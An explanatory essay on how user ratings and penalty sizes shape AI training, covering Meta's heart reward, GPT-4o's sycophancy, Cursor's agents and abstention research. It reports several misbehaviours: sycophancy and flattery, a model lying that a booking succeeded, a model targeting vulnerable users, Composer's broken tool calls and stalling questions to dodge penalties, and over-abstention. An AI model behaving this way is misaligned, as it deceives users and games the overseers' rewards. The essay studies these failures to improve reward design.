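Ratings can mislead even when few are missing. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Microsoft Research in which almost everyone gave a rating. In it, 297 workers in the United States each wrote two documents with help from GPT-5.3: a proposal on a four-day week for city employees and a plan for a client's move to hybrid working. The order of the two tasks varied.

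For the first document, the team randomly assigned 153 of the workers to an assistant with two planning steps. It had them specify their message, reader and goal, then generated options for the analysis and structure. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window and editor, as everyone did for the second document.

GPT-5.4 graded all 594 documents from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, after the team removed the formatting. With the planning steps, first documents scored 0.089 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.155), a small effect of about 0.29 standard deviations. People who rated 52 of the first documents found a larger difference of 0.44 points (0.16 to 0.72). They saw the formatting, which may have increased the difference, but GPT-5.4 also used a narrower range of grades than people.

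The workers' own reports after the first document pointed the other way:

| Average after the first document | With planning steps | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the AI, out of 5 | 4.40 | 4.77 |
| Feeling of control, out of 5 | 3.78 | 4.09 |
| Mental load, out of 10 | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap in helpfulness was 0.34 points (0.17 to 0.51). A worker who spent eleven more minutes on a slightly better document could reasonably call the tool less helpful. Each worker also saw only one version of the assistant, so they could not know what they would have written with the other.

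Users rated the assistant before a later benefit appeared. On the second document, when nobody had the planning steps, the group that had used them earlier still scored 0.070 points higher (0.004 to 0.136) and took about as long as the others. Kewenig and colleagues found that this group also gave the AI clearer instructions. The study took place in one session, and the team did not register its analysis in advance. Still, training the assistant on those helpfulness ratings would have pushed it to drop the planning steps.

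### When the right answer is unwelcome

Suppose a reader has promised to take a child to the library on Saturday and asks the model to confirm that the children's room will be open. The correct answer is no, and the reader may give it a thumbs-down out of disappointment. The fluent summary's "seven days a week" would get a thumbs-up because the reader would rate it before finding the room closed.

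Naveed and Fain (2026) came close to testing this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with one version told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and two told to be agreeable to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the default on 59.6% and the most agreeable on 8.7%.

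The researchers then had 200 people discuss topics such as banning single-use plastics, each with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points below the default for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

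The discussion topics in these studies have no correct answers and the accuracy test was separate, so participants were not knowingly choosing falsehoods. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of a colder tone. If tone is the cause, a developer could fix the problem by rewording the answer. The two agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time.

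*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. The thumbs-up rate was higher than the baseline in conversations flagged as having a moderate or severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a theory of persecution. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for reviewing research papers, users found harsher reviews less helpful and rated the section on weaknesses the least accurate. Some of those criticisms may have been wrong, and the ratings alone can't distinguish a wrong criticism from an unwelcome one.

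### Does a thumbs-down carry more information than a thumbs-up?

A rating is informative about quality to the extent that good and bad outputs receive it at different rates. Two ratios capture this:

$$L_{\text{down}} = \frac{P(\text{down} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{down} \mid \text{good})} \qquad L_{\text{up}} = \frac{P(\text{up} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{up} \mid \text{bad})}$$

Suppose 80% of a model's summaries are good. Users vote down 3% of the bad ones and 0.5% of the good ones, so $L_{\text{down}}$ is 6. They vote up 1% of the good ones and 0.5% of the bad ones, so $L_{\text{up}}$ is 2. A thumbs-down then raises the chance that a summary is bad from 20% to 60%, while a thumbs-up raises the chance that it is good from 80% to only 89%.

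The advantage disappears if users vote down good summaries for telling them unwelcome truths. If they vote down 1.5% of the good summaries instead of 0.5%, $L_{\text{down}}$ falls to 2, and two-thirds of all thumbs-down go to good summaries. A larger negative weight would then mostly penalize good summaries.

Some evidence suggests that downvotes often point to real faults. The paper-review tool's team examined the downvoted comments and found that 71% were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail, and another 6% came from errors in reading the document. But calculating $L_{\text{down}}$ also requires knowing how often users downvote good comments.

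Positive feedback is also noisy. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both chat collections, and that users sometimes praised a model for going along with an inappropriate request. In one collection, many of the praised replies were responses to attempts to get around the model's safety rules. In the other, praise tended to follow unusually good prompts, so the noise depends on who is using the product. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about equally common before praise and complaints, so they can't explain most of the complaints.

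A written complaint can be much more useful than a thumbs-down because it may identify the fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in 2,000 answers and asked models to revise them with or without feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. With complaints from real conversations, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. These later results are weaker evidence because a fix meant satisfying the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read it. The automatic check for fixes also agreed only weakly with people on those conversations.

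Only 47.9% of the real complaints raised a point that should apply to every user who asked the same question. The rest were often personal, like a request to make a pasta recipe vegan when the original question hadn't mentioned it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort the complaints, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. A thumbs-down comes with no text to sort, so a developer can't tell a complaint about personal preference from one about a factual error, such as a wrong opening day.

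A developer can estimate both ratios for a particular product by having people check the quality of separate random samples of outputs that users voted up, voted down and did not rate. The unrated sample matters most, because without it the developer cannot tell how many good outputs users left unrated.

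## What happened when companies trained models on user ratings?

Meta and OpenAI have both trained deployed chatbots on users' reactions and published accounts of what went wrong. Meta's comparison of three versions of its general chatbot is the easiest result to interpret, because the versions differed only in how much heart reactions counted.

### Meta trains a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues first trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. The training data was one million replies from real conversations, each with up to ten earlier turns and a label for whether the user had given a heart. A random sample of that size would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the team selected examples to bring the number to 100,000, or 10%. As a result, the model's scores overstate the real chance of a heart, but they can still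 be used to rank replies.

The predictor scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. It was poor at separating true answers from false ones, so the team expected it to improve only tone and style. It would probably not have penalised the fluent library summary for saying "seven days a week".

The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Two more reward models, which had learned from paid annotators, scored helpfulness and safety. Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts. The policy wrote four replies to a prompt, the reward model for that set picked the best one, and training made that reply more likely. In simplified notation, training maximised

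$$0.7\,H + 0.3\,S + w\,L$$

where $H$, $S$ and $L$ are the average scores for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and $w$ is the weight on hearts. The three versions used weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7 throughout, but its share of the total fell from 70% to 64% and then 54%. Adding a reward dilutes the others even when nobody lowers their weights.

Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least one million prompts for each:

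| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | 9.7% more | 28% more |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rise of 9.7% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%, but the rise of 28% is clear. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the gaps in score are more informative. If the average gap of 0.25 were typical, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that annotators prefer the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the gap of 0.07.

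Users tend to give a heart as they leave, which led the model trained with the weight of 0.3 to sometimes say goodbye when nothing in the conversation called for it. When one user typed gibberish several times, the model said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

But the goodbyes can't explain much of the rise in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" grew by about 2 percentage points, and those replies received twice the usual number of hearts, so the extra goodbyes would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% rise must have come from other changes, most likely in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

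The predictor was also roughly right about hearts. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, and both figures fall within the margin of error of the live test, where users did give more hearts. But a heart is a poor measure of whether a reply helped, and a better heart predictor would not have fixed that.

### Version 12 of Meta's chat characters

A second Meta team aimed for engagement. For CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the model behind the company's chat characters between January 2024 and April 2025. The first seven came before the public launch, and Meta deployed the other eight to users. In each cycle, the team gathered recent conversations, paid annotators to compare replies, retrained its critics, trained a new model and ran a seven-day live test. The annotators' comparisons provided the main reward, and predictions of user behaviour supplemented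 it.

The live tests measured engagement in two ways. Breadth was the average share of the test period in which users were active, and depth was the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight public versions improved both. Version 11, for example, raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

Version 12 was the exception. Breadth rose only 0.05% and depth fell, even though the critic's win rate for the new replies was above 70%. The critic failed to predict what Meta wanted, whereas the heart predictor had roughly predicted hearts. The critic was trained mainly on data from paid annotators, so this failure shows that rewards based on paid work can also go wrong, and it is not evidence against user ratings in particular.

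The team partly blamed version 12's emojis, but these had already become much more common in version 11, which did very well, so they probably don't explain the whole drop. The emojis were also hard to remove. In one experiment, the team deleted all emojis from the text the critic read, so that it could no longer reward them. The average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns, which previous versions of the model had written. A model can therefore pick up an unwanted style from logs of user conversations even when the reward doesn't encourage it.

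After version 12, Meta used predicted thumbs-ups to help rank training examples, rather than as a direct reward. The predictors had the biases towards farewells, flattery and wordy answers that Nie and colleagues had found, and the team had just seen how far reinforcement learning could exploit a flawed score. For each user message, a model writes several candidate replies and a reward model scores them. The best reply goes into the training set if it scores above a threshold, and the next version learns by imitating the replies in that set. Predictions of thumbs-ups and of continued conversation also contribute to the ranking.

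Ranking limits the damage because it only chooses among replies the model has already written. If 1% of replies contain a pointless goodbye and the team picks the best of four, at most about 4% of the chosen replies can contain one, however highly the predictor scores them. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update changes what the model writes next. Ranking protects less if a developer trains on the chosen replies, ranks the new model's replies, and repeats this many times. Han and colleagues did roughly this, with four candidates per prompt over about 10,000 steps, and their model still learned to say goodbye too often.

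Meta also benefited from using recent user conversations as a source of training prompts, which doesn't require ratings. The team trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The newer prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% compared with the older ones.

### OpenAI adds a thumbs reward to GPT-4o

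On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

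OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations, added fresher data and made other adjustments. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

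OpenAI has not published the weights, but simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Recall the reader who hopes that the children's room will be open on Saturday, and compare a truthful reply with a pleasing one. Let $\Delta_p$ be the truthful reply's lead on the primary reward and $\Delta_u$ the pleasing reply's lead on predicted user ratings. If the developer adds the two rewards with weights $w_p$ and $w_u$, the pleasing reply wins when

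$$\frac{w_u}{w_p} > \frac{\Delta_p}{\Delta_u}$$

If the pleasing reply trails by $\Delta_p = 0.4$ on the primary reward and leads by 0.8 on user ratings, it wins once ratings have more than half the weight of the primary reward. For a small compliment, $\Delta_p$ might be only 0.04, and then just over a twentieth of the weight is enough. A modest weight on ratings therefore affects tone and flattery first, because those qualities barely change the other rewards.

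The same arithmetic explains why testing changes one at a time can miss the problem. Suppose the truthful reply leads the pleasing one by 0.4, the thumbs reward cuts that lead by 0.3, and the other changes together cut it by 0.15. The truthful reply stays ahead if OpenAI adds only the thumbs reward or makes only the other changes, but the pleasing reply leads by 0.05 if OpenAI does both.

The evidence doesn't show that thumbs ratings alone caused the episode. OpenAI blamed the combination of changes, and it has released no experiment that removes the thumbs reward and keeps the rest. ChatGPT also had a problem before the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and other leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with the chatbot. The Decoder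 adds that the March version, which OpenAI restored, also had sycophancy problems.

### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI ran its usual automated tests before the release, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that could affect the launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for the model discouraged it and its researchers had discussed the risk.

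The company also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen users. Users seemed to like the new version, based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But the training had included a reward for thumbs-ups, so good thumbs ratings were weak evidence that the model had improved. Flattery also tends to raise all of these measures, so none of them would show that it was a problem.

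As the remaining check, experienced staff talked with the model before launch, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to The Decoder, the team responsible for the model's behaviour did find the version too sycophantic, but management approved it because users in the live test came back more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews with current and former employees, also reports that OpenAI put the test results ahead of the team's concerns. In both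 versions, OpenAI relied on favourable user data despite a warning from people who had assessed the model.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account a few days later concentrated on how OpenAI approves releases. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to trying new versions early. Problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when the live test looked good.

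Later statements give less detail about the ratings. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not describe the change. It also said that OpenAI still looked at whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, which is similar to the measure that reportedly favoured the sycophantic version.

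OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the most specific remedy. OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early live tests of the standard model, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

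These are large reductions, although the same kind of critic may have supplied both the reward and the test scores. They suggest that developers can train against a known fault directly rather than relying on other rewards to outweigh it. This works only if someone has noticed the fault and built a critic to detect it.

OpenAI also kept training one part of ChatGPT on user behaviour, the GPT-5 router, which chose a model to answer each message. The router was trained on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. This is less risky than rewarding the text itself, because a router can choose an unsuitable model but can't make that model more flattering.

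### An earlier warning from simulated users

Months before the GPT-4o update, researchers had shown that this kind of training could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs ratings from language models simulating users. In one setting, the trained model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed in a way the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and it soon learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

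In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some gave it good ratings for encouraging a harmful plan. The team limited these users to 2% of the total and described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model used the descriptions to identify them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing standard safety data into the training set did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the set. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The team then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of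 making them, which is harder for a critic to recognise as misconduct.

Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. Later failures in real products, GPT-4o's flattery and Meta AI's needless goodbyes, were milder, and neither OpenAI nor Meta reported that its model had singled out vulnerable users.

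Company-wide averages could easily miss such targeting, though. If a model gives harmful replies 80% of the time to 2% of its users, and all users are equally active, 1.6% of all replies are harmful. A reviewer who reads 40 random replies has about a 50% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged outputs from the conversations used in training, because general tests may never include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

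### Should ratings be a reward at all?

Han and colleagues argue for learning from users because paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and their judgements may not reflect what ordinary users want from a chatbot. User reactions are also plentiful. They don't come as matched pairs of replies, but on a public dataset, a reward model that learned from separate good and bad labels was only about 3% less accurate than one that learned from direct comparisons.

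Williams and colleagues point out that a model can tailor flattery more easily to users than to annotators, because users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, while the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply. Memory of earlier conversations gives the model more information about the user. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it increased sycophancy in general. Nie and colleagues preferred annotators as the main source of reward because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, while the team could control the quality of paid comparisons.

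People who accept using ratings in training disagree about how to use them. Han and colleagues favour a low weight. At a weight of 0.1, their model earned more hearts, lost little helpfulness and did not repeat goodbyes the way the model at 0.3 did, but the share of replies containing "bye" still almost tripled. Han and colleagues also suggest counting the heart reward only when a reply scores well on helpfulness. A pointless farewell would then earn nothing if the helpfulness model recognised it as unhelpful, but a cheerful falsehood that the model missed could still be rewarded.

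Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on its early training from human feedback, responded to OpenAI's account by writing that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, went further and argued that rewards should never come from users. He reasoned that a model learns to manipulate people when it games user ratings, whereas gaming a maths test leads it to produce bad answers. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) said that small fixes might help, but that fully solving sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models.

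A developer who decides against using ratings as a reward can still use them to find faults. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so staff could read those replies, identify the fault and write training examples that correct it. Targeted repairs can work well. The team working on Meta's characters noticed from user conversations that the model often answered Hindi speakers in English. The team collected examples of the failure and new comparisons to correct the critic's preference for English, and the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%.

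This method is slow because people have to diagnose each fault. Users also rarely give a thumbs-down to faults they enjoy, such as flattery, so a team looking for sycophancy would have to read replies that users voted up as well.

OpenAI's stated remedy was to measure later outcomes. This is appealing because users usually rate a reply before they act on it, but its value depends heavily on which outcome the developer measures. The sycophantic GPT-4o, for instance, reportedly did better on return visits. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a reply, since a user's decision to stay reflects many conversations and many other factors.

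The library would get a better measure by asking readers after their visit whether the information was right. Few would answer, and their answers would arrive days after the reply. There would probably be too few answers to train a reward model, but the library could use them to check whether the summaries with the most thumbs-ups also turn out to be true.

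## How does the size of a penalty change what a model chooses to do?

A developer who wants fewer false statements might increase the penalty for each one. The effect depends on what else the model can do. If it can decline to answer without a penalty, a heavier penalty for false statements will make it decline more often, including on some questions it would have answered correctly.

### When is an answer worth the risk?

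Suppose a good output earns $a$, a bad one costs $b$, and abstaining, which means declining to answer or to show a suggestion, earns 0. If the output has a chance $p$ of being good, its expected reward is

$$pa - (1-p)b = (a+b)p - b$$

This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Suppose a reader asks whether the children's room will open on Good Friday. The notice lists the room as open on weekdays but doesn't cover public holidays, and the model has a 70% chance of answering correctly. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50% and answering earns 0.4 on average. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75% and answering loses 0.2 on average, so abstaining is better.

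Only the ratio of penalty to reward affects the threshold, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Tripling the penalty has less effect when the penalty is already large relative to the reward. Increasing the ratio from 1 to 3 raises the threshold by 25 percentage points, but increasing it from 9 to 27 raises the threshold by only about 6, from 90% to 96%.

A developer can also discourage guessing by rewarding abstention. If the reward for abstaining is $c$, the threshold becomes $(b+c)/(a+b)$. When the reward for a good answer is 1, rewarding abstention with 0.75 and not penalizing errors gives the same 75% threshold as penalizing errors by 3 and not rewarding abstention.

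### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published a simple example of this rule. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the editor shows either the prediction or nothing. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain suppose that a suggestion should appear only when its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing, so the threshold is 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance.

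Here the penalty is only a third of the reward, which makes sense if a bad suggestion is a minor distraction. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for factual questions, where mistakes matter more. At its 85% threshold, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85.

Cursor trained Tab on programmers' reactions by releasing a version, recording which suggestions they accepted, updating the model and repeating the process. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher.

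Those two figures nearly cancel out, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model had made 1,000 suggestions and programmers had accepted 300, the new one would make 790 in the same situations and programmers would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487. On these assumptions, Tab stopped showing many unwanted suggestions while still showing about as many useful ones.

Unlike the illustration, the reward Cursor uses in production also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Cursor compared two whole models, so its figures don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

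### What if the model must always answer?

The table returns to the Good Friday question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer:

| Reply | Chance of being right | Expected reward, penalty of 1 | Expected reward, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will be closed" | 70% | 0.4 | −2 |
| "It will be open" | 30% | −0.4 | −6 |
| "I don't know" | | 0 | 0 |

If "I don't know" is available, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 changes the best reply from "closed" to "I don't know". Without that option, "closed" is best under both penalties. Changing $a$ and $b$ rescales and shifts every answer's expected reward in the same way, so the most likely answer still has the highest expected reward.

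A heavier penalty therefore changes the goal of training only when some option avoids the penalty, although it can still affect how training reaches that goal. This reasoning treats every answer as either good or bad. Summaries and explanations can also be partly good, and a cautious, half-useful one may be the option that avoids the penalty.

### Penalties for wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep stating falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. A correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess can't lower the score. Nine of the ten popular tests it reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

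"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Putting the reward $a = 1$ and the penalty $b = t/(1-t)$ into $b/(a+b)$ gives a threshold of $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%.

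The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. A follow-up paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer it would score about −56 points per hundred questions, against about −5 for GPT-5-mini.

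### Do models respond to a penalty in the prompt?

The follow-up also stated the scoring rule to four leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

In other tests, models responded even less to the size of the penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100, answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence, yet the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models answered almost every question even as the stated penalty grew.

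A model can abstain more because of a prompt's wording without following the threshold it states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have increased it.

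Much of this abstention was excessive. At a threshold of 50%, the models with the extra line answered about 7% of questions. Moon also had them answer every question, estimated the chance that each answer was right, and kept only the answers whose estimate was above the threshold. This method scored higher, keeping 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. However, it needs questions with known answers to tune the estimates, and estimates tuned on one set of questions sometimes did badly on another.

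### Training with a penalty

Penalties have a much stronger effect when they are part of the training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model on maths problems, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a different penalty for errors in each copy:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
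| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

The light penalty removed nearly half of the errors and lost only about one correct answer per hundred problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 errors per hundred problems but lost about 25 correct answers. The more cautious of these two models is the better choice only if one error does more harm than about seven correct answers do good.

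On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell back to 10%. A developer who stopped the run at the peak would have thought the model couldn't solve easy puzzles.

The right reward or penalty for one model can be wrong for another. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two models a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" to medical multiple-choice questions. One model declined 41% of the questions and its errors fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, while the other declined every question. The same approach failed to reduce errors on open-ended questions, mainly because the models rarely said "I don't know", so training had few such answers to reinforce.

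### How training can ignore or overshoot the penalty

Group relative policy optimization can cancel the effect of a penalty's size, because it subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the spread. Suppose a model writes two correct answers and two wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the average is 0 and the spread is 1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4 and the spread is 5. In both cases, the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

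He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so this happened often. They stopped dividing by the spread and trained one model to follow whatever accuracy target the prompt gave. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. It still missed the 90% target, and it fell furthest short on tests of obscure facts.

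Training can also make a model abstain on questions it could answer correctly. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a mix of questions it could answer and many it usually got wrong, so answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the typical probability that the model would answer an easier question fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01. When the team forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

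Training on the hard questions had taught the model to decline questions in general. When Che and colleagues removed the rewards for those questions and left everything else unchanged, the model kept answering the easy ones. A model that has stopped answering also has trouble recovering, because it produces almost no correct answers for training to reinforce. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also weakens. A larger model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

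The average reward rises from below zero towards zero during such a collapse, so a developer who watches only the reward will see steady improvement. The team chose a training mixture on which answering every question would earn a negative average reward, and an easier training set might not cause a collapse.

Their remedy was to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, with one reward for correct answers and another for accurate confidence. The developer applies the threshold only after training, and so can change the penalty later without retraining. With this method, the small model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

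### Exits that nobody planned

A model can avoid a penalty by choosing an option that nobody designed as a way to abstain. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two such options that appeared while Cursor was training Composer, its coding agent, on user reactions.

Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, which in effect gave it a score of zero. A failed attempt at a hard task could earn a negative reward, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

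Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a task has a 20% chance of success. An attempt then scores −0.6 on average, so the model does better by making a broken tool call that scores 0. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, the model does better by attempting the task.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions, which was harder to prevent because asking is sometimes the right thing to do. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so asking a question instead of editing avoided any penalty for bad code. Composer began to put off risky edits this way, and the share of replies that contained edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but has not published the new formula.

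Penalizing questions would be one way to make a model attempt more edits. If a successful edit scores 1 and a failed edit scores -1, asking a question with no penalty is better than making any edit with less than a 50% chance of success. A penalty of 0.4 per question lowers that threshold to 30%. A penalty of 1 would make asking no better than making an edit that is certain to fail, but Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

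### Vague summaries and explanations

A summariser can rarely decline the task, but it can avoid a heavy penalty for false statements by being vague. The library's rubric gave 3 points for saying that the children's room opens on weekdays and subtracted 5 for a false statement about opening times. A summary that says "the children's room remains available" neither earns the 3 points nor loses the 5.

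Naming the days is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 5/(3 + 5), or 62.5%. A model that is right 85% of the time earns 1.8 points on average by naming them. Raising the penalty to 27 moves the threshold to 90%, and the same model then loses 1.5 points on average by naming the days. If it switches to the vague sentence in 100 such summaries, it removes 15 false statements and 85 true ones.

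Rejecting a whole summary for a single error creates even more pressure to be vague. If each detail has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a summary with four details has a 66% chance of containing no errors, and one with ten details has a 35% chance. Unless the reward also rises with coverage, the safest summary is one with almost no detail, such as "The library has announced some changes".

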